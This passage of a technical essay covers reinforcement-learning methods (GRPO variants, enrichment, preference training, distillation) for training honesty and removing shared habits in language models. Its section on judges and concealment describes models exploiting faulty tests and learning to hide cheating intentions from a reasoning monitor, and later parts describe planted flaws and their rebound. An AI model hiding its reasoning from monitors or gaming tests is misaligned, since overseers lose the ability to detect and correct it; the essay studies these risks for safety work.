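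Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method reduced hallucinations by 28.9 percent and raised a combined measure of truthfulness by 21.1 percent across four benchmarks. Both Qwen and Llama models improved, with and without retrieved documents. *TruthRL* also reports that abstention rose during training on one set of questions and fell on another, so the model did not simply learn to abstain everywhere.

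The reward sets a fixed threshold for answering. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering beats abstaining only if p is above one half. With a penalty of c for wrong answers, the threshold is c/(1 + c), or 90 percent for a penalty of 9. That fits Bottman and Oblomkov's finding that a model that was right on 70 percent of its attempts almost entirely stopped answering under such a penalty. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards for abstention push models toward excessive caution, and it adjusts the reward during training as the model's knowledge changes.

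None of these rewards would help if all eight rollouts guessed. The rewards would be 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but the advantages would be the same.

### When one reward outweighs another

A trait can vary and still have little influence on the update. In the worked group with the 0.2 bonus, honesty accounts for only about 5 percent of the variance in reward. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, warns that adding rewards together before normalizing them can let high-variance components dominate, even if the developer meant the others to count.

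*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loss of information. If one of two rollouts satisfies one requirement and the other satisfies none, their total rewards are 1 and 0. If the better rollout satisfies two, the totals are 2 and 0. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages in both cases because it divides by the standard deviation.

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately. It then takes a weighted sum of the results, using weights the developer chooses, and rescales that sum across the batch. In the example with two rollouts, meeting both requirements now gives an advantage twice as large as meeting one.

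Liu and colleagues tested this on tool use, where the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row is a clear case of a small reward being outweighed. The model sometimes produced the right format before training and was rewarded for it, yet the format disappeared. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 points for format.

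With separate normalization, a reward with a small weight still has a small effect. In the worked group, GRPO gives an honest rollout an advantage 0.45 higher than a dishonest one with the same answer. GDPO, with weights of 1 and 0.2, gives a difference of 0.40 before the final rescaling. Separate normalization helps more when honesty is rare. If only one wrong answer in the group is honest, the difference is 0.60 under GDPO and 0.47 under GRPO. GDPO amplifies a judge's mistakes in the same way, because a single false "honest" label in a group has the same effect on the advantages as a correct one.

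One of the paper's examples also fails, in which two binary rewards add up to 1 in every rollout. Whenever one reward is 1 the other is 0, so their normalized values are exact opposites and cancel if the weights are equal. GDPO then gives zero advantages, as GRPO does, rather than the nonzero advantages claimed in the paper.

If every rollout gets the same honesty score, subtracting the group mean leaves zero before any weighting. Rescaling across the batch can't restore the honesty signal, since the advantages in each group already sum to zero.

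*GDPO* found that lowering the weight of an easy reward often fails to stop a model from pursuing it and neglecting a hard one. Halving the weight of a length reward barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit on competition problems. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this change, the GDPO method raised accuracy on those problems from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Copying this design for honesty would be a mistake because the model would get no reward for admitting doubt about a wrong answer, where the admission matters most.

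### Judges and concealment

Confidence and abstention are easy to check, but for traits such as unsupported claims or misleading reasoning, a developer usually needs a judge model with a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals* is a 2026 example of this approach for tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric can make the reward depend on almost any trait a reader can recognize, so it helps when the existing reward ignores the trait. But if every rollout in a group fails a criterion, the shared penalty still cancels when the group's mean reward is subtracted.

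Judges also make mistakes, and training favors whatever causes them. If the rollouts in a group are all equally dishonest but one has wording that fools the judge, the honesty reward can reinforce only that wording.

The risk is most serious when the judge reads the model's reasoning. Suppose all eight rollouts exploit a faulty test and pass it. Seven mention the plan in their reasoning, and a judge subtracts 0.5 from each of those. The rollout that doesn't mention it gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. Training now favors hiding the plan, which removes the evidence of the exploit, but it has no signal against the exploit itself because every rollout uses it.

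OpenAI researchers saw concealment of this kind in a real training run. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to read the reasoning of another that was learning to write code, and penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this pressure made the coding model more capable and better behaved, but with too much, it kept cheating at a significant rate and stopped stating its intention. The researchers recommend against strong optimization pressure on a model's reasoning.

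Models may not disclose what influenced their answers even when training leaves their reasoning alone. In Anthropic's experiments with misleading hints, models rarely mentioned the hint, although no penalty discouraged them from doing so. This limits what an auditor can infer when a model doesn't mention an influence, but it is no reason to reward the omission.

A better approach is to score something the model cannot improve by hiding the trait. RLCR compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answer was right, so misstating that confidence lowers the reward on average, however persuasive the surrounding text is. For other traits, a developer can penalize the final answer or action and use the judge of the reasoning only as an independent check, outside the reward. This is probably the safer default, but in the faulty test example, all eight rollouts would still get the same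 penalty.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

Many more papers address zero-variance groups. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 58.8 percent of the steps of one GRPO run with groups of eight. The share rose from 53.6 percent early in training to 61.8 percent late in training. The proposed remedies either replace these groups or give them advantages from another source.

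**Resampling.** *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling it uses to replace uniform groups does not necessarily slow training much, because the longest answers determine how long a batch takes.

Filtering of this kind can discard information about a trait. DAPO filters on accuracy. If all eight answers are correct and only one is honest, a 0.2 bonus for honesty would give the honest one an advantage of +2.65, but the filter drops the group first. A developer who adds a trait reward should therefore filter on the total reward. *Prompt replay* (2026) uses less compute by storing prompts that recently gave mixed results and reusing them with fresh rollouts. Models trained this way learned faster at first but ended up level with the baseline.

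**Entropy-based advantages.** Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, give every token in an all-correct group a positive advantage and every token in an all-wrong group a negative or zero one. Their method is called RL-ZVP, for reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts. If H is the model's entropy at a token, the advantages are

αH when all answers are correct

−α(H_max − H) when all answers are wrong

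where H_max is the highest entropy in that answer and α is a scaling factor. The choices on which the model was most undecided get the largest rewards and the smallest penalties.

**Virtual rewards.** *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* proposes AVSPO (Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization), which adds invented reward values to uniform groups, those whose rewards are all equal, when such groups become common. AVSPO uses the invented values only to compute the mean and standard deviation, and the model does not train on them directly because they have no corresponding text. When 55 percent of groups are uniform, it adds six values to a group of eight. If the real rewards are all 0, the invented ones range from about 0.017 to 0.1, and each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.73. If the real rewards are all 1, the invented ones are lower, and each correct answer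 gets an advantage of +0.73.

**Historical baselines.** Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, sort prompts into clusters by meaning and keep a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. The baseline for a group is

b = w × (cluster mean) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

and the method blends the variances with the same weight. The weight w is higher when the cluster's history is less uncertain. Suppose the cluster has a success rate of 25 percent and w is 0.8. The baseline for an all-wrong group is then 0.2 and each answer gets about −0.52. In an all-correct group, each gets about +1.55. *Shrinking The Variance* similarly mixes the mean for a prompt with the mean across prompts, and proves that this makes the updates less noisy.

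All four methods report gains on math:

| Method | Model | Comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO resampling | Qwen2.5-32B | 42 to 50 on one competition benchmark, when added to DAPO's other changes | *DAPO* |
| RL-ZVP | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 31.1 to 33.9 and 49.9 to 55.1, averaged over six benchmarks | Le and colleagues |
| AVSPO | Six Qwen2.5 models, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 4 to 6 points | *Advantage Collapse* |
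| BV-Blend | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5 to 51.7, averaged over six scores | Chang and colleagues |

Le and colleagues also tested resampling. With Qwen3-8B and the same number of updates as GRPO, it used 5.3 times as many rollouts and scored 49.6, slightly below GRPO's 49.9. They also tried RL-ZVP with a flat advantage of +1 or −1 instead of the entropy formula, on the smaller model and three benchmarks. This version scored 46.9, against 46.8 for GRPO and 49.9 for the full method. That result is hard to reconcile with AVSPO, which reports gains of 4 to 6 points even though its advantages are also flat across an answer. The difference may come from the size of the advantages, the models, or AVSPO's small training set of 500 problems. RL-ZVP's own gain depends on tuning α, and it disappeared at half and at three times the best value.

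Historical information can also hurt performance. Chang and colleagues found that a fixed weight of 0.5 reduced the average score to 43.7, below GRPO, so the gain depends on knowing when the history is reliable.

These methods use information about correctness that GRPO ignores when every answer in a group gets the same reward. If all eight answers are wrong, making them less likely leaves more probability for other answers, some of which may be right. But by the earlier baseline result, without division by the standard deviation, replacing the group mean with a fixed baseline would not change the direction of the expected update. The reported gains therefore probably come from less noise, a different balance between easy and hard prompts, or a useful bias. The AVSPO paper acknowledges that its method introduces bias and argues that a biased update is better than none.

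### Why a push against every answer does not single out the trait

None of these formulas identifies which part of the eight answers is the bad habit. RL-ZVP comes closest, but it distinguishes parts of an answer only by their entropy. A claim of certainty that the model writes almost automatically has low entropy, so it gets nearly the largest penalty when all answers are wrong and almost no reward when all are right. RL-ZVP treats correct grammar and the word "the" the same way, because they also have low entropy.

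With a historical baseline, a penalty that every rollout receives can at least affect the update. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct and claim certainty, and each is penalized 0.5 for that claim. Subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty. If the baseline instead dates from before the penalty was introduced, each rollout gets an advantage of about −0.5 before any scaling. The update then makes all eight answers less likely, but most of the freed probability goes to the answers that were already most likely, and nearly all of those also claim certainty.

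The arithmetic is simple if the claim depends on a single choice with a prevalence of 0.99. In 100 rollouts, 99 make the claim on average. Each lowers the log-odds of the claim by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, in units of the learning rate, for a total of 0.495. The effect of the one remaining rollout depends on its reward:

- If it also loses 0.5, it raises the log-odds by 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the total is zero.
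- If it escapes the penalty, its advantage is zero and the 0.495 remains.

So the part of the penalty that falls on every possible answer averages to zero, leaving the difference in reward multiplied by p(1 − p), the same weak signal as before. The historical baseline delivers that signal through many small updates instead of an occasional large one, which may reduce noise but doesn't strengthen the signal. At a prevalence of 0.9999, each update is a hundred times smaller still.

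A cluster or batch average also does not help with a habit that differs only between prompts, for the reason given earlier for batch-wide baselines.

In BV-Blend, the penalty would also soon have little effect on the advantage, because the running averages give 90 percent of the weight to the newest batch. If every rollout in a cluster shows the trait, a new penalty of 0.5 lowers the historical mean by 0.45 after one update and by 0.495 after two. From then on, subtracting the historical mean cancels the penalty almost as completely as subtracting the group mean does.

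The trait can still become less common in an individual run by chance. At a prevalence of 0.999, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 rollouts contain no exception. Without exceptions, the small updates against the trait accumulate with nothing to offset them. The trait may then become slightly less common and mixed groups more frequent, at which point a reward that favors the exceptions can reinforce them. But an early exception that happens to get a negative advantage makes the trait even more common.

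*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR* shows that penalizing uniform failure can bring out answers a model rarely gives. Training could reinforce those answers because the checker could recognize them as correct once they appeared. Methods for zero-variance groups do not reliably make samples more varied. Entropy fell steadily under RL-ZVP, while BV-Blend kept it higher than GRPO did. A developer who tries one of these methods against a shared habit would need to count the samples without that habit during training, because a rising accuracy score would not show whether any had appeared.

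## Supplying the behavior the model never samples

When every rollout overclaims, a reward for honesty has no honest answer to reinforce. The developer has to get honest answers from another source, such as the same model under a different prompt, a stronger model or a person. They can then add these answers to the groups or train on them in a separate stage.

### Why higher temperature and larger groups often fail

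The easiest approach is to sample more randomly. Before choosing a token, the sampling program can divide the logits by a temperature T. A T above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely. For a choice between two options, this divides the log-odds by T. If the probability of an answer that expresses certainty is 0.999 at T = 1, it would fall to 0.99 at T = 1.5 and 0.97 at T = 2. The share of mixed groups of eight would rise from 0.8 percent to about 8 and 22 percent.

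Raising the temperature also affects every other token. Suppose a derivation takes 300 tokens and the model has a 0.999 chance of avoiding a fatal slip at each one. About 74 percent of derivations avoid a fatal slip at the normal temperature, 5 percent at T = 1.5 and fewer than one in 10,000 at T = 2. This overstates the damage because the model can recover from some slips in real derivations, but the group may still lose most of its correct answers in gaining its exceptions.

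*Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to token-level randomness. Its method starts with rollouts from a smaller model of the same family, whose answers vary more but stay coherent, and gradually replaces them with the larger model's own. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 8.8 points on one math competition with a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the source. However, the smaller model probably learned from similar data, so it may well overclaim too. A developer should check how often its answers do so before relying on it.

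Larger groups fail because they are still unlikely to contain a sufficiently rare behavior. If the model admits doubt once in a million rollouts, a run of 102,400 rollouts has a 90 percent chance of containing no such admission, however the program groups them. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that no sampler can create a gradient on a prompt the model never solves, and the same is true of a trait with a prevalence of exactly 1. Even when rollouts differ, adding more brings diminishing returns. *SALT* (2026) reports that the gradients of individual rollouts overlap and cancel so much that the number of effectively independent signals levels off as the group grows.

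### Prompting for the behavior

A model that never volunteers doubt may still express it when asked. In some rollouts in each group, the developer can use a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) to ask the model to say how sure it is. The developer then computes the update using the original prompt, without the instruction, so that the model learns to be honest about its uncertainty without being asked.

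Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of help enrichment and work out what it does to the update. Let π(x) be the probability of answer x under the original prompt and q(x) its probability under the enriched one. Answer x now appears q(x)/π(x) times as often as it should, so training behaves as if the reward were

R′(x) = R(x) × q(x)/π(x)

In their example, a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, and enrichment changes these to 0.10 and 0.02. Both answers earn a reward of 1, but their effective rewards become 10 and 0.5. Multiplying each rollout's contribution by the importance weight π(x)/q(x) removes the distortion.

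Suppose the system prompt raises the rate of honest answers from 0.1 percent to 50 percent and changes nothing else. An honest rollout then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and an overclaiming one gets 0.999/0.5, or about 2. These weights restore the original objective, so the corrected update equals, on average, the one from ordinary sampling, and the push toward honesty is as weak as before. The only difference, as with a historical baseline, is that the push is spread over many small steps instead of a few large ones.

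Without the weights, each honest rollout counts 500 times as much as it should under the original objective. When nearly every sample shares a habit, this distortion trains the model out of it, but it also amplifies anything else the system prompt introduces. Kim and Barke simulated an enriched policy that favored answers worth 0.5 over answers worth 1. Uncorrected training got stuck at a reward of 0.5, while training on the true gradient found the better answers.

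A developer could avoid weights by also updating the model under the enriched prompt. But that trains the model to be honest when asked, and the change may not carry over to the original prompt.

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 595 math problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts. The hint was the opening part of a reference solution. The paper's method updates the model on the original problem with importance weights. The paper proves that successes get an average weight of p/q and failures (1 − p)/(1 − q), where p is the success rate without the hint and q is the rate with it. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on the hard training problems and on three separate benchmarks, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter model.

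| | Hard problems, 7B | Benchmarks, 7B | Hard problems, 3B | Benchmarks, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.0% | 27.8% | 1.0% | 23.5% |
| Best method that updates under the hint | 6.8% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 24.0% |
| Original problem, with importance weights | 6.2% | 31.7% | 1.3% | 25.2% |

The corrected method did best on the benchmarks at both sizes. But the 3-billion-parameter model barely learned the problems it could not already solve, as one would expect if successes are weighted by p/q and p is close to zero. This result comes from one run with one random seed, and the gap nearly vanished in a smaller model. Still, the hard problems are a closer comparison to a missing trait than the benchmarks are.

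Exact weights are also hard to compute for long answers, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 300 tokens is 10 percent less likely without the hint, the product is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Agrawal and colleagues apply clipped ratios to individual tokens, and they advise using the shortest hint that produces any success. Kim and Barke generate many answers in parallel and pause when the answers' weights become too unequal. They then copy partial answers in proportion to their weights, drop others, and reset all weights to their mean. Under certain assumptions, this makes the variance grow in proportion to length instead of exponentially.

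Kim and Barke tested both versions on Qwen3-1.7B, using 500 math problems that the model solved about 2 percent of the time. Ordinary GRPO led for roughly the first 250 of 500 steps and then fell behind. By the end, it solved fewer problems in repeated attempts than the untrained model, while both enriched versions solved more. The corrected version's lead was statistically significant in repeated attempts but not in single-attempt accuracy.

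Neither paper tests a system prompt that brings out a trait, so applying their results to overclaiming is an inference. A sensible schedule would leave out the weights at first so that honest answers become common under the original prompt, then restore them once the two prompts produce honesty at similar rates and the weights are close to 1.

### Adding demonstrations to the group

If no prompt brings out the behavior, the developer can add an answer from another source to the group. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LUFFY. Each group has seven of the model's own rollouts and one solution written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of all eight, without dividing by the standard deviation. If the model's seven answers are wrong and the demonstration is right,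 the demonstration gets an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = +0.875 and the others get −0.125 each. Once all eight are right, every advantage is zero, so the model stops learning to imitate the demonstration.

An importance weight for the demonstration would need DeepSeek-R1's probability for each token. Yan and colleagues set that probability to 1 for convenience, which leaves the student's own probability π as the weight. The update to a token is then proportional to π(1 − π), the same factor that weakens the signal for a rare exception. They found that with this weight, the student learned to copy tokens it already gave high probability and neglected the unlikely ones. Performance rose quickly at first but soon leveled off, ending about where ordinary training did.

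LUFFY replaces the weight π with π/(π + 0.1). For a token with probability 0.01, this raises the factor from 0.0099 to 0.082. For a token with probability 0.001, it raises the factor from 0.001 to 0.0098, whereas an ordinary supervised example would give a factor of 0.999. The increase can never exceed tenfold. LUFFY therefore helps with behavior that has a low probability under the student, but much less with behavior whose probability is close to zero.

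| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six math benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

LUFFY improved math performance without the losses on other tasks that came with fine-tuning. On a hard set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward fell to zero under ordinary training but rose steadily under LUFFY. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) used LUFFY's mix of one outside answer and seven of the model's own rollouts as a baseline for a different method, in which models continue from stored partial solutions. In Agrawal and colleagues' version of that method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model finished at 16.4 percent on the benchmarks, below the 17.6 percent for ordinary GRPO.

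A demonstration differs from the model's own rollouts in many ways, and the whole text gets the same advantage. Under LUFFY, the student's answers grew toward the length of DeepSeek-R1's. A developer who only wants to remove overclaiming should therefore have a person or another model rewrite just the claim of certainty in the model's own rollouts.

### Two honest answers in a group of eight

In the usual group of eight, two answers are correct, six are wrong, and all eight overclaim. Suppose the developer replaces two of the wrong answers with versions that reach the same wrong result but express doubt, and adds a bonus of 0.5 for honesty. The rewards become 1 for each correct answer, 0.5 for each replacement and 0 for the other four wrong answers. Their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation is about 0.415.

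| | Correct, overclaims | Wrong, overclaims | Wrong, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, with or without the bonus | +1.73 | −0.58 | none |
| Two honest answers, no bonus | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Two honest answers and the bonus | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |

With the bonus, the two honest answers have a total advantage of +0.60. Without it, their total is −1.15, so adding honest samples alone would make the model less honest. The total without the bonus depends on which two of the eight answers the developer rewrites, because the plain reward measures only correctness. Of the 28 possible pairs, 15 have two wrong answers and a total of −1.15, 12 have one correct answer and a total of +1.15, and one has two correct answers and a total of +3.46. The average over all 28 pairs is exactly zero.

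As in the earlier example of doubt, the bonus has to exceed 1/3. At 0.2, each honest answer would still get −0.24.

An honest answer also has a much larger effect on training than an overclaiming answer with the same advantage. If the model overclaims 99.9 percent of the time, an overclaiming answer changes the log-odds of the habit by only 0.001 times its advantage, while an honest answer changes them by 0.999 times its advantage, provided the program applies no importance weight. This helps when the honest answer's advantage is +0.30, but when it is −0.58, training strongly discourages honest answers, which the model almost never gives anyway.

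### Supervised examples, preference pairs and corrected teachers

The developer can also leave the groups unchanged and correct the habit in separate training. Besides supervised fine-tuning, the two main options are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and distillation, which trains the model (the student) to match a teacher's token probabilities. The teacher could be a repaired copy of the same model or the model itself under an honest system prompt.

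These methods differ in how strongly they can correct a habit that the model always shows. For one yes-or-no choice where the habit has prevalence p, we can compute how strongly each method pushes the log-odds of the exception. The table assumes a reward difference of 1, a DPO strength β of 0.1 and a teacher that shows the habit 10 percent of the time.

| Training signal | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
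| Reward, on the model's own samples | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| Supervised example without the habit | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Preference pair, at the first step | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Distillation, averaging over the teacher's choices | 0.89 | 0.899 |
| Distillation, averaging over the student's choices | 0.067 | 0.0091 |

The rows can't be compared with each other because each method has its own learning rate, but the change across columns within each row is meaningful. From one column to the next, the reward signal falls to a tenth of its value, while the signal from a supervised example or a preference pair hardly changes.

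**Supervised examples** push hardest when the habit is universal, because the size of the push is p. But fine-tuning trains the model to copy the entire text, including its length and style, and can move the model much further from its starting point than training on its own samples. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning lowered scores on the benchmarks outside math by about ten points. If every example expresses doubt, the model may also learn to doubt everything, which would be another shared habit, so the set should include easy problems on which confidence is right.

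**Preference pairs** can isolate the trait. Let m be the log-probability of the honest answer minus that of the overclaiming one, and m_ref the same difference under the reference model. DPO minimizes

−log σ(β(m − m_ref))

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. If both answers share a derivation and differ only in the last sentence, the derivation's log-probability cancels out of m. Only the last sentence gets a push. GRPO's blind spot comes from a similar cancellation, but here the canceled part is the one the developer wants to leave alone.

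However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, not on how likely either one is. Training can lower the probability of both, as long as the overclaiming one falls faster. It can also stop too soon. Suppose the honest ending starts at one in a million and β is 1. By the time it reaches one in 1,000, the weight on each update has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.001 and the loss is almost zero, yet more than 99 percent of groups of eight would still contain no honest answer. A smaller β delays this. Whatever the β, the developer should count honest answers in fresh samples, because a low loss does not show that there are any.

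**Distillation** uses a teacher model to set the direction and size of the correction at every token. Its effect on a universal habit depends on how the student and teacher are compared. Many programs have the student generate the text and compare the two models only on the tokens it sampled. If the student never samples the honest continuation, the comparison never includes the token that the teacher would reinforce most, and the average push again contains p(1 − p). The program can avoid this by still having the student generate the text but comparing the full probability distributions at each position, averaged over the teacher's probabilities. The student then trains on situations it reaches itself, and the higher probability the teacher gives the honest continuation affects the update even though the student never sampled it.

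The student also picks up the teacher's other habits. A teacher made from the same model has fewer habits that are new to the student than an outside teacher does, but it is also more likely to share the student's flaws.

### Making room for the alternative before reinforcement learning

Separate training only has to reduce overclaiming enough for reinforcement learning to work on it. If it lowers the prevalence from 99.99 to 90 percent, 57 percent of groups of eight will contain responses both with and without overclaiming, and training with a suitable reward can then reduce it further.

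In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues tested such a sequence on a planted flaw. They trained models to follow an incorrect hint in multiple-choice questions, then tried to remove the habit with similar questions and correct answers. The exploit rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a hint but answers as the incorrect hint suggests when it sees one.

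| | GPT-OSS-20B, exploit rate | Accuracy without hints | Qwen3-4B, exploit rate | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before planting the flaw | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| With the flaw | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 58.0% | 3.6% | 46.9% |
| GRPO | 6.3% | 55.5% | 79.1% | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 8.0% | 56.5% | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 58.5% | 1.4% | 49.4% |

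GRPO alone worked on the larger model, so that model must have answered without following the hint in some samples. GRPO failed badly on the smaller model, but a short round of fine-tuning beforehand fixed this. According to He and colleagues, some rollouts then answered normally, which gave GRPO differences in reward to learn from. The lack of signal may not fully explain the failure, because GRPO also halved the smaller model's accuracy on questions without hints, which a lack of signal alone would have left unchanged.

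PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) creates contrast in another way. It stores flawed answers, cuts them off at random points and has the model continue from there, with a separate group for each starting point. It trains the model only on the continuation. A model that always follows the hint when it writes an answer from the beginning may sometimes recover when it continues from partway through, and those recoveries can earn a higher reward. On the larger model, the differences between methods are small in absolute terms. With 200 test questions, an exploit rate of 1.7 percent is about two questions and 6.0 percent is about seven.

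Geodesic Research argues for intervening still earlier, in line with its toy model of starting conditions, because long reinforcement learning on capabilities may instill bad habits that are hard to remove with later training. It therefore wants the model to be unlikely to explore those habits before this reinforcement learning begins. One method is alignment pretraining, which makes good behavior more likely from the start by adding text to the pretraining data. The group now prefers midtraining, a later stage that continues pretraining on selected data, because developers can apply it to an existing model.

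The case for acting early fits the evidence that reinforcement learning reduces variety. But a good starting point does not by itself protect the alternative to overclaiming, because overclaiming can still spread when it appears in samples that are rewarded for something else. Geodesic Research says that replications of alignment pretraining have found that its benefits degrade, and that nobody has seriously tested how far a good starting point can go. It has begun such tests by training large open models on agent tasks.

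Some researchers propose shaping the motives that a model explores as well as its actions. A model could write the same working code because it wants to solve the user's problem or because it wants to pass the tests, and a reward for passing tests would be the same in both cases. Since many motives can lead to the rewarded action, the developer might be able to favor a good one without reducing the reward. Inoculation prompting is an existing technique of this kind. During training, the prompt permits a shortcut that the reward unintentionally favors, so taking it counts as following instructions, and the model is less likely to cheat once the permission is removed.

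This proposal addresses a real gap, because samples that look the same can hide a motive as easily as a habit. Success is hard to measure because researchers have to infer motives from behavior in new situations or from internal activity. A penalty based on internal activity could teach the model to hide the motive. A capable model might also steer its own exploration to protect its existing motives. The existing evidence does not clearly distinguish a change in motives from a change in actions.

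### Beneficial-trait training at OpenAI

The best evidence for correcting traits later comes from OpenAI. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes adding a small amount of trait training to an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run, so the correction happened during task training rather than after it.

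A language model wrote realistic conversations for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains, such as health and law. It was instructed to create difficult situations, with competing values or uncertain facts, in which neither generic helpfulness nor a refusal would be enough. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computation on the standard data alone.

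On held-out conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on the trait, against 0.406 for the comparison model. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment, safety and health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant. When the researchers limited the trait data to health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. It scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks, against 0.136 for the comparison model.

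The most useful control kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait reward improved seven. This matches the calculation for the two honest answers, which also needed a suitable reward.

Refusals explain part of the change but not most of it. They rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats. In pairs of answers where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. It did at least as well on the capability tests, and its score on one software engineering benchmark rose from 23.4 to 30.5 percent.

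These results do not show that a reward can remove a habit that every sample shares. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not specify the algorithm or count the traits within groups, and their samples probably varied a lot, because the conversations were hard and each was judged on several criteria. But this variation suggests a workaround, which is to train on conversations written to test the habit. The habit may vary there even if it never varies on ordinary math problems, and the improvement may carry over, as it did from health to code.

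### Acceptance tests

A repair can look successful in training and still fail in use, so the developer should first test the model on prompts that were in neither the repair data nor the reinforcement learning, sampling several answers to each without any special system prompt. For overclaiming, the test set should include problems the model usually solves as well as ones it usually fails, because a model that doubts everything would pass a test made only of hard problems. Kim and Barke warn that a metric computed from enriched samples can keep rising while performance on the true objective falls.

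The next test is to resume ordinary task training without the trait reward and check the trait at regular intervals, because a low rate right after the repair may not last. The test matters most for repairs made before or during reinforcement learning, since the correctness reward may favor the old habit. He and colleagues ran a milder version by fine-tuning their repaired models on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the flaw. In GPT-OSS-20B, the exploit rate roughly doubled, rising from 6.0 to 11.5 percent for the model repaired with supervised training, from 6.3 to 12.7 for GRPO and from 1.7 to 3.8 for PEARL.

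A harsher test is to train the corrected model on bad data again. He and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-20B a broad flaw by training it on insecure code, after which 29.5 percent of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples cut this to 3.6 percent, but training on 500 new examples of insecure code raised it to 9.6 percent, and 6,000 raised it to 17.4 percent. When GRPO followed the fine-tuning, the rate stayed below 1 percent through 6,000 examples and reached 3.2 percent at 18,000. With PEARL, it stayed near zero throughout.

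Reinforcement learning does not always make a repair last longer. The supervised repair of Qwen3-4B held up better than PEARL on the narrower flaw of following hints when the researchers used more bad data. Fine-tuning can target a single cue directly, but a broad flaw has many starting points, and PEARL's continuations cover more of them.

OpenAI's trait-trained model also resisted harmful training. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered its score on general alignment questions by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a comparison model. But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may have come from reinforcement learning in general. A better comparison for an acceptance test is a model with the same amount of ordinary training but no repair.

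The developer should also decide in advance how much rebound is acceptable. An exploit rate of 12.7 percent is twice GPT-OSS-20B's rate right after its GRPO repair, but less than half its rate of 26.1 percent before anyone planted the flaw.
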